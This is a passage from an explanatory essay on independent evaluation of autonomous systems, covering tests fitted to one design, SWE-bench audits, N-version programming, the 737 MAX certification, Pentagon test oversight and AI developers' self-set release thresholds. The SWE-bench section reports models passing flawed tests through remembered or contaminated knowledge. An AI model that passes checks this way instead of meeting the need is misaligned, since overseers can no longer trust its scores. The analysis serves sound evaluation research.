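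Swartout and Balzer argued that the limits of technology force changes to a specification. If cold weather cuts the drone's range from 15 km to 12 km, the health service has to accept 12 km or wait for better batteries. They also argued that people discover new requirements while implementing a system. Suppose the team fits a thermal camera to avoid bystanders, and one night it shows a patient who has collapsed in her garden. The service may now want every drone to report such cases, a requirement that careful planning at the start would not have produced.

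Autonomy makes the objection stronger. Nobody knows exactly what a learned component can do until engineers have trained and tested it, and much of *K* also comes from testing. For example, a team may not learn how many gardens have washing lines until it runs test flights. The Department of Defense recognizes this when it recommends building small, cheap versions early to check and adjust the requirements.

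A stronger form of the objection is that there is no real distinction between requirements and designs, because every specification carries out some vaguer, earlier wish. The same sentence is then a design to the people who expressed the wish and a requirement to the people who have to build the thing, as with the choice of a drone.

This is a good argument against finishing the requirements before starting the design, but it still relies on the distinction between them. To say that the batteries forced the range down, somebody has to distinguish how far away patients live from how far the drone can fly. Nuseibeh kept the description of the problem separate from the description of the solution, even though he wanted to develop both together.

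One possible reply is that requirements and designs may develop together as long as each statement records where it came from and why. This works well for the drone's shorter range. If the entry reads "12 km, because of cold batteries; patients live up to 15 km away", the service can see which villages it is failing and can restore the old figure when batteries improve. If the entry keeps only the 12 km figure, the requirements no longer cover those villages.

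The case of the collapsed patient is also manageable. The idea came from a prototype, but the service can adopt it as a need by requiring, in its own words, that staff learn within five minutes that a patient has collapsed outdoors. A rival could meet that requirement with an alarm on the patient's wrist.

The reply is weaker against assumptions that nobody notices. A busy engineer might not write down that wheels turn when an aircraft is on the runway, because it seems too obvious. In Salem and colleagues' pedestrian-crossing example, the written record helped only after the modelled car had hit somebody. The practitioners whom Gotel and Finkelstein studied also had little incentive to record reasons.

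People can also supply a reason afterwards. If someone asks why the drone must scan, its makers could write that patients feel safer when it pauses. That might be true, and the health service could check by asking the patients. The company with the radar would want the health service to ask, but the makers of the scanning drone would have little reason to suggest it.

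## When the evaluation fits only one solution

Suppose the makers of the scanning drone also write the tests for the health service's next purchase, and include one for the five-second hover. Their drone passes and the radar drone fails, but nobody has found out which is more likely to hurt a child.

The makers may have been perfectly honest. The argument against designers writing their own evaluation criteria does not depend on cheating:

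1. Designers know their own solution better than any other.
2. When they describe success, they tend to describe it in terms of that solution.
3. A test based on such a description measures how closely a system resembles the solution.
4. Resemblance to the solution is a poor guide to whether a system meets the need.
5. So a pass is weak evidence that the system meets the need.

The step from the description to the test follows almost by logic alone, because a test can only check what is in its description. The other premises are empirical, and any of them could be false on a particular project.

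Designers almost certainly know their own solution best, which is also an advantage. An engineer who knows that her camera performs poorly in low sun will think to test it at sunset.

The claim that designers describe success in terms of their own solution is less certain, because a designer who spends time with nurses may well describe it in terms of patients. The evidence for the claim in physical systems is mostly expert opinion. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, warn that US military programmes are rewarded mainly for their own success and may develop metrics that suit their own needs but nobody else can reuse. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, quotes a software reliability standard under which the case for a system's reliability is not meant as "a retrospective justification of the solution", presumably because this was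 a concern.

Resemblance to an existing drone is a useful guide only if someone has first checked the original against the need by other means. If years of service had shown that scanning drones hurt nobody, for example, a new drone that behaved the same way would probably be safe too. The makers' own drone necessarily resembles itself, so they learn nothing new when it passes.

It can be useful for testers to look at the steps a system takes as well as the outcome. Tate wants evidence that a system behaves correctly for the right reasons, because those reasons carry over to situations that nobody will test. Porter and colleagues want measures of progress during a mission, because too many things affect its final result. In their example from American football, a single play is easier to judge by the yards gained than by whether the team won. Yards gained is a fair measure because every team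 has to move the ball, whereas counting completed passes would be unfair to a team that wins by running. The argument against self-written criteria therefore applies only to steps that a good rival system could leave out.

### Wrong rejection and wrong acceptance

Let *A* be the set of behaviours that would be acceptable to the people who need the system, and *T* the set that the test accepts. A perfect test would have *T* = *A*. Otherwise it can go wrong in two ways:

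- *Wrong rejection*: the test fails behaviours in *A* \ *T*, meaning those that are in *A* but not in *T*.
- *Wrong acceptance*: the test passes behaviours in *T* \ *A*, meaning those that are in *T* but not in *A*.

A route planner shows both. A delivery robot 0.8 m wide has to cross a 100 m yard without touching a 2 m wide van parked in the middle, so its centre must stay at least 1.4 m from the van's centre line as it passes. The engineers' own planner passes on the left, stays 1.6 m from that line for 20 m and otherwise drives straight. The engineers use this as the reference path and require other planners to stay within 0.3 m of it on average. The table ignores the short turns in and out.

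| How the robot passes the van | Average distance from the reference path | Test result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left at 1.6 m (reference) | 0 m | Pass | Gets across |
| On the right at 1.6 m | 0.64 m | Fail | Gets across |
| On the left at 1.1 m | 0.10 m | Pass | Hits the van |

The measure wrongly rejects the second path, which passes safely on the right, and wrongly accepts the third, which ends in a collision. Accepting the second path requires a limit of at least 0.64 m, but rejecting the third requires one below 0.10 m. No limit can correct both errors, because the measure ranks a crash above a safe crossing. The engineers may not notice the problem, because their own planner gets a perfect score.

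Researchers score driving software this way. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) presents nuPlan, a benchmark for self-driving cars. In its open-loop test, the planner proposes a path but does not steer, and the score depends only on how close that path is to the one a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its choices affect what happens next. Here nuPlan also counts at-fault collisions and departures from the drivable area.

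The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree partly because open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives and usually ignore broken rules and how other road users respond. In closed-loop tests on *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners had almost the same overall score, but one drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. An open-loop test could not have shown this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far along the route the car gets.

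A better measure helps more than a better threshold. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), earlier work found no reliable correlation between distance from a reference path and closed-loop driving scores. The study examined a broader open-loop score that includes collisions and progress. Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score, although some planners ranked differently on the two. Eight planners is a small sample, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulator, so even a perfect correlation would not establish how well the planners drive on real roads.

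### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

The best measurements of wrong rejection come from software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a bug report on an open-source project. The model is given the report and the code, but not the tests. The tests come from the same set of changes as the human programmers' fix, and the model's fix has to pass all of them.

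OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flaws that could cause a correct solution to fail.

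| Type of flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Number (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the problem description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flawed problems | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, and an unfair test is one reason a model fails, so these percentages do not describe the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of all 500 are flawed, and the true share may be higher because nobody audited the other 362 in this way. The sample was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, since models rarely fail such tests.

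One of the problems concerned a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignored type annotations in the code. The human programmers fixed this with a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the problem description doesn't mention the name. A solution that draws the right diagrams with a differently named function therefore fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

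Another problem has tests that check too much. The human programmers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function together. The description given to the models covered only one, a missing root of zero, but the tests covered all three. Whether the tests wrongly reject a model that fixes only the missing root depends on what defines *A*. If the description defines it, that fix is enough. But the project's maintainers needed all three repairs, so for them the tests were right and the written requirement was incomplete. A reviewer who traced each test back to a line in the description would have found two with no matching line.

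OpenAI had already tried to remove such problems when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the 500 are the ones that passed. Expert review alone evidently misses many flawed problems.

The audit also suggests that a pass can be weak evidence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software, which helped it meet the requirement.

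OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells models that are scored on the benchmark, and a model's failure can be blamed on a bad test. But it was reporting faults in a benchmark it had helped to create, and it gave examples that outsiders can check.

In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspect. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

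This time the reviewers also looked for wrong acceptance. They found tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Even the higher figure may be too low, because both reviews started from the tasks the filter had flagged.

A model can also pass a broken task. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of the 56 could be incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch, but the agent review found that problem in only about 30 tasks. In the others, the model may have guessed what the tests required or seen the original fix during training.

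OpenAI explains that programmers wrote the original tests to validate a specific change, not to serve as a standard for every possible solution. The tests were good for that purpose but became unfair when other people used them to judge rival solutions.

### What carries over to physical systems

The same thing can happen with a drone. A team sensibly writes a test to check that its own scan still works after each software update, and a purchasing manager later copies the test into a competition.

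The percentages for software do not apply to physical testing. Software tests often refer to parts of a program by name, so a correct program can fail just because it uses different names, whereas a tape measure works on any package. Wrong rejection could therefore be less common in physical testing. The nearest physical equivalent is test equipment that needs data from inside the system, such as an instrument that requires a log of threat ranges from a military vehicle.

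A wrong rejection would also be harder to notice in defence procurement. OpenAI could run a model 64 times on every problem and have engineers work out why it failed. A defence ministry may see only two or three designs for a vehicle, and a company that expects to fail an unfair test may not bid at all. If only the designers' own system takes the test, nobody will see it wrongly reject another design.

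Wrongly accepting a system has more serious consequences in a vehicle than on a benchmark. Porter and colleagues point out that winners of AI competitions have often struggled on other measures. They see a strong risk that the best performer on a chosen set of metrics will not be the best at the mission.

### A blind spot in two people

A designer who has not thought of a hazard will not design for it or write a test for it. The system then passes because of the same omission that makes it dangerous. A separate tester might think of the hazard, but how much she helps depends on how often she misses the same things as the designer.

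Suppose the designer and the tester each miss a given hazard with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one person's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same hazards. Then:

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Designer and tester | *ρ* | Probability that both miss a hazard | Missed by both, out of 1,000 hazards |
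|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Partly alike | 0.5 | 0.055 | 55 |
| One mind | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the tester misses 55% of the hazards that the designer missed, although she misses only 10% overall. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of hazards that both miss, from 10 to 19.

The last row is a little unfair to designers who test their own work. A designer who returns to a problem a week later with a checklist will notice some things she missed before, so the correlation between what she misses the first time and the second is probably below 1. But an experiment with programmers showed that the correlation can be well above 0 even between two people who have never met.

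### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N*-version programming, separate teams write *N* programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a vote decides which output to use. The method is meant to protect against programming mistakes, assuming that different teams will make different ones. Airbus used two such programs to control the wing slats and flaps on its A310 airliner, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

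In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each version had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, which had exposed its ambiguities. The students knew they had to work independently, and the experimenters told them not to discuss the project.

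Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the observed failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases.

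| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The difference between 1,255 and 127 is about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Shared teaching is not one either, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities.

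Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the programs' limited precision it gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Others used the angle between three points to check whether they lay on a straight line, but forgot that it could be either 0 or 180 degrees and checked only one. Knight and Leveson thought neither mistake came from a flaw in the specification.

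### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of *N*-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. This section relies on that reply for the critics' views, so it presents them as their opponents quoted them.

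Avizienis complained of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and his colleagues also thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small, with a six-page specification that one student had implemented in 327 lines. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those from the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. They added that all the experiments, including UCLA's, had used students. They also noted that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether failures were independent. The UCLA group had not published a test of independence.

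Their reply about the size of the problem is relevant to how requirements become designs. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. Programmers who follow the same detailed design will naturally write similar programs. Knight and Leveson's shorter specification left the method open, which gave programmers more room to differ.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a later experiment led by David Eckhardt of NASA and reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs using methods close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was a member of the group. According to Knight and Leveson, the results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently.

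The narrow conclusion that nobody should assume independence therefore seems sound, but how strongly the faults of professional teams are correlated remains an open question. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might give different results, but saw no obvious reason to expect fewer shared failures. The programmer in their experiment with the most experience of real-time systems shared several faults with others.

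Using more than one program still improved reliability. The average program failed on about 0.0007 of the cases, while the average group of three, using a majority vote, failed on about 0.00004, or roughly 17 times less often. If failures had been independent, however, groups of three would have failed on only about 0.000001 of the cases, so a buyer who assumed independence would have expected a system more than thirty times as reliable as the real one.

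A buyer also cannot check independence at the failure rates aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, the test time needed is three divided by the failure rate, which comes to about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years with one aircraft.

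Interest in the method has revived. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. Copies of one model have far more in common than two groups of students 3,000 miles apart, so it would be rash to treat their outputs as independent votes without measuring how often they fail together. The same caution applies when one model writes both a program and its tests.

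### Why separate people miss the same things

One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. This alone can make the errors of people who never communicate highly correlated. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 hazards are fairly obvious, and a competent person misses each with probability 0.02. The other 100 are obscure, and she misses each with probability 0.82. She then misses 100 hazards on average, or 10%, as before. A second person with the same abilities, working alone, also misses 100 on average. Both miss about 68 of the same hazards rather than 10, and almost all of these are obscure.

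Knight and Leveson argue that if programmers are likely to make a particular error, the people who prepare test data are likely to make it too. They cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Comparing the outputs of two programs doesn't reveal an error they share. If both mishandled the 180-degree case in the same way, they would agree and both be wrong. Some engineers had proposed such comparisons to avoid the need for a separate test oracle, running two versions on a great many cases and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed.

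The correlation may be even higher on a real project. Knight and Leveson took care to start from a sound specification, whereas designers and testers often share a faulty one. If their shared document assumes that wheels always spin up on a runway, neither will question the assumption, however carefully they work. Designers and testers may also have learned from the same textbooks and practised in the same simulator.

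A tester in another building, or even another company, may therefore still miss what the designer missed, because what she knows matters too. Suppose the drone's designer misses 10% of hazards, and the health service can ask one of two people to look for the rest. An experienced drone engineer also misses 10%, but her misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the designer's. A district nurse knows little about drones and misses 30%, but her misses are independent of the designer's because she thinks about patients, dogs and garden gates. If the health service chooses the engineer, 5.5% of hazards get past both her and the designer, compared with 3% if it chooses the nurse.

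## Who should write the evaluation criteria

An outsider's independence protects patients only in the parts of the evaluation that she controls. The district nurse would be much less useful if the health service asked her only to carry out the engineer's tests, because she could measure every landing honestly and never get the chance to ask about dogs or garden gates.

### Four roles in an evaluation

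An evaluation involves four jobs, which different people can hold.

| Role | For the delivery drone | What a careless or biased holder might do |
|---|---|---|
| State the need | Patients must have their medicine in hand within two hours | Forget the patients who cannot walk |
| Set the criterion | At least 95 of 100 packages must land within 3 m of an agreed spot | Choose a measure or threshold that suits one drone |
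| Run the test | Fly 100 deliveries and measure each landing | Pick calm days and open lawns |
| Judge the result | Decide whether 98 good landings are enough when the other two packages fell in a pond | Explain away the pond |

Suppose the drone's makers hire an outside laboratory and give it their criterion. The laboratory picks the gardens and the days, flies 100 deliveries, finds 98 packages within 3 m and reports a pass. This is good evidence about where packages land, but it doesn't show the health service whether patients got their medicine, and a bedridden patient can't fetch a package from the lawn. The test missed this problem, even though the laboratory ran it independently, because the makers' criterion covered only landing distance.

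The laboratory had little say in judging the result, either. Comparing a score of 98 with a threshold of 95 takes no judgement, so whoever chose the threshold had already made most of the decision. A looser criterion, such as "lands safely near the patient", would leave more to the judge, so it would matter more who employs her.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers usually describe independence by the evaluator's relationship to the developer. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, distinguishes three kinds:

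- *Technical independence* means that the evaluators did not help to develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution.
- *Managerial independence* means that they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developer's permission.
- *Financial independence* means that the developer does not control their budget.

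The laboratory has some managerial independence, because it chose the gardens. It has little financial independence, because the makers pay it and can hire another laboratory next time. Its technical independence is weaker than it looks, because although none of its staff built the drone, they accepted the makers' criterion and, with it, the makers' idea of a good delivery.

"Independently tested" can mean several things, so a reader has to ask which of the four roles the outsider held and who could have overruled her or cut off her funding.

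### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air on 29 October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was automated rather than autonomous, because it applied a fixed rule to the reading from one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The case is relevant because of how Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved the assumption behind the safety assessment.

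Boeing had to rate the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't, and chose "major" for normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic". The usual guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, so the lower rating allowed failures 10,000 times as often. The lower rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it quickly.

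The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 Boeing simulator trial, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and the outcome was judged catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result, but the committee found that they had not reported it to the agency.

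Boeing needed to know how often pilots would respond late, not their average response time, so the slow pilot mattered even though one case doesn't show that pilots are usually slow. If MCAS misfired once in 100,000 flight hours and every late response caused a crash, meeting the limit of one crash in a billion flight hours would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 responded late. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 crews, none of them late. A few sessions with test pilots could not support such a claim, and one session had produced evidence against it.

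The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) reports a second problem. Boeing tested its hazard ratings in the simulator by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same fault could set off. The accident crews did, and the NTSB found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

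| Role | Who held it for unintended MCAS activation |
|---|---|
| State the need | Congress and the FAA, through law and airworthiness rules |
| Set the criterion | Boeing, which chose the hazard rating using assumptions consistent with FAA guidance |
| Run the test | Boeing |
| Judge the result | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA itself |

The FAA accepted the assumption when it certified the aircraft in 2017. It had delegated much of the detailed approval work to Boeing employees, which the law allowed, partly because the company had far more specialists than the agency did. Those employees held a public role but worked for Boeing, so they had neither managerial nor financial independence from the company.

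The four-second assumption had support in official guidance, so an outside body had helped to write it, and Boeing had not simply invented an easy criterion. The assumption was still wrong for this failure, and Boeing had evidence against it that the FAA lacked. An outside evaluator with the same guidance and no access to the 2012 trial might well have accepted the rating too.

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating the safety assessment of a critical design feature of an airliner until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing can still run most of the tests itself.

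### Who holds the roles in US defence

US law separates the operational test agencies from the organisations that develop weapons, but each agency still belongs to the military service that wants the weapon. Congress therefore created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, which oversees the services' tests and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A letter from members of Congress who oppose recent cuts to the office (Senator Warren's office, 2026) traces its origin to poor testing of the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

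For autonomous systems, the rules for operational testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. It distinguishes four sets of data:

| Data | Purpose | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Assess the model once training is complete | Yes |
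| Independent test | Evaluate how it performs in operation | No |

The independent set must share no examples with the others. It must represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples. It must also draw on existing scenarios, such as those the military uses for planning, because scenarios that predate the design cannot have been written to suit it.

Secrecy is one-way, because the programme manager must give the operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The testers can then look for gaps in the training data, such as a lack of snow in the data for a vehicle detector, and test the model under the conditions it missed.

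The manual also requires the operational test agency to define what counts as an adequate test. One suggested measure is how much the test data differ from the training data. Suppose a model has to recognise 95% of enemy vehicles and recognises 97% of those in a test set. If the test images are nearly identical to its training images, the testers can reject the test as inadequate even though the model passed it.

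But the 95%, like other required performance levels, comes from the programme's requirements process, and a joint test team helps to choose the measures. So although the agency sets the criterion for a good test, the people buying the system still help to set the threshold it must meet.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The programme manager, whose own programme is under examination, helps appoint the "trusted agent" who maintains the test data. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so its procedures do not cover a drone that learned to fly by trial and error. The Department of Defense plans to add both techniques when testing methods mature.

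### The cuts at the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

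A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have affected their views, but they have direct experience of the work.

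| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per post (calculated) | 2.1 | 5.8 |

Sources give different staffing figures. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official who gave a total of 94 people, including military staff. GAO's breakdown of authorised civilian posts adds up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, which suggests a partial recovery. Even with 45, each post would cover nearly twice as many programmes as before.

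The list is shorter partly because some programmes had merged or been cancelled, which does not by itself mean less scrutiny of active weapons. The office removed others because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

The cuts affected all three kinds of independence. The office was legally independent of the services, but its budget depended on a secretary who also wants weapons delivered quickly, and he could cut it by nearly 80%. According to auditors' findings quoted by Senator Warren's office, losing its senior civilian deputies weakened the office's standing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Technical independence suffered too, because an official who doesn't understand electronic warfare has to rely on the developer's explanation. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped a contract with the Institute for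 Defense Analyses, which stored the data.

However, former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. That is plausible because the services' own agencies still run the tests, but it depends on those agencies raising problems that their own commanders would rather not hear about.

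Since then, outsiders have also found it harder to check the office's work. On 30 July 2026, its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon justified this by saying that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The risk is real, but a reader without a military access card can no longer find out whether a weapon failed its tests.

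The matter was still unsettled in late 2026. Congress had already required the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and in June the office was analysing its own workload. The next annual defence authorisation bill, an obvious place for further changes, was still unfinished in mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026).

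KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes another audit, published in October, which suggests that criteria from the top do not always reach individual projects. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are in the rest, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The memo was only guidance, so in practice each project decided how far to turn the memo's principles into requirements.

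### The case for designers

Designers often know best how their system will fail. The drone's engineer may know that its flight computer takes forty seconds to restart, which is harmless at 100 m over a field and dangerous at 5 m over a patient. A tester working only from the contract would have no reason to interrupt the power during a descent.

Outsiders can also choose the wrong test. A safety inspector from crewed aviation might spend weeks studying how the drone behaves at altitudes it never reaches, while a software specialist might count detected pedestrians without checking whether the drone avoids them. Outside experts on a new kind of system are scarce, and many of them learned the subject by working for a company that builds it.

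Boeing's specialists had the knowledge that the FAA needed. An evaluation would have lost access to the simulator result whether it excluded designers or left them in control.

Designers can inform the evaluation without deciding its criteria. They can be required to hand over known failure modes, earlier test results and the assumptions on which the design depends. They can also propose tests, but only in addition to the outside evaluator's. Let *T* be the set of behaviours that pass the evaluator's tests and *D* the set that pass the designer's extra tests. A system that has to pass both must behave within *T* ∩ *D*, which can never be larger than *T*. Extra tests therefore cannot cause the evaluator to accept a dangerous drone that she would otherwise have rejected. If designers could remove or replace her tests, she might accept such a drone.

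Extra tests can still cause wrong rejections, as the five-second hover did with the radar drone. In a competition, someone other than the makers has to check that each added test traces back to a need. When the health service is testing only one drone, an unnecessary test mostly wastes the makers' time.

### Early involvement and a single test team

The Department of Defense's guidebook for autonomous systems advises programmes to involve testers in writing requirements and to use a single test team. In December 2025, GAO recommended that policy require testers to take part in acquisition strategies. This seems to conflict with testers' independence, since a tester who helps write a requirement will later judge a system against it.

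There are strong practical reasons to follow the advice. If a draft says that the drone shall wait when a person is "near" the landing spot, a tester will ask what "near" means before anyone signs a contract. If the question first came up two years later, it could lead to a dispute and a redesign. A single team also avoids flying the same hundred deliveries twice, and it can follow a fault from the first simulation to the last field trial.

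The danger grows the longer the team works together. After two years with the developers, the tester may see the five-second hover as a normal part of any delivery. If she helped write the faulty phrase "within 3 m of an agreed spot", she also has to admit her own mistake when she reports the problem. People who interpret a requirement the same way also tend to miss the same hazards.

If the tester writes a criterion from the patients' need before any prototype exists, it cannot have been fitted to the prototype. Involving her early can therefore make the criterion more independent of the design, provided that the record shows its date and original wording. If the drone later keeps missing a threshold and the joint team agrees to relax it, people who want the project to succeed have lowered the standard, so someone outside the team should have to approve the change.

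The 2024 manual combines the two approaches. Its joint test team must inform requirements, requests for proposals and contracts, while the operational test agency reserves data that developers never see. The reserved data protect against tuning to particular scenarios, but not against a bad measure that everyone has already agreed on. If the team has decided to count people detected in camera images, the reserved data will also be camera images, and the radar drone will fail on them too.

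It would probably work to have one team plan the trials and share the measurements, and to let a separate evaluator add scenarios, question the criterion and publish her own conclusion. This costs more than having one team write one report. The evaluator also needs enough staff to read the data, and the cuts at the Pentagon's test office have made that harder to provide.

### AI developers and their own thresholds

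Companies that build the most capable general AI models hold more of the four roles than Boeing did. They largely decide for themselves which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards, and they run many of the tests. The FAA could refuse Boeing a certificate. Federal testing of AI models before release, by contrast, is voluntary, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

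Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its criteria in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. In the earlier version, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

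One argument for the change is that a pause by one company might not make the public safer if a less careful rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway. But the decision now depends partly on the competition, so Anthropic could treat two models with identical test results differently because a rival was closer to matching one of them. Anthropic set the old criterion, decided that it no longer served its purpose and wrote the new one, all without needing outside approval.

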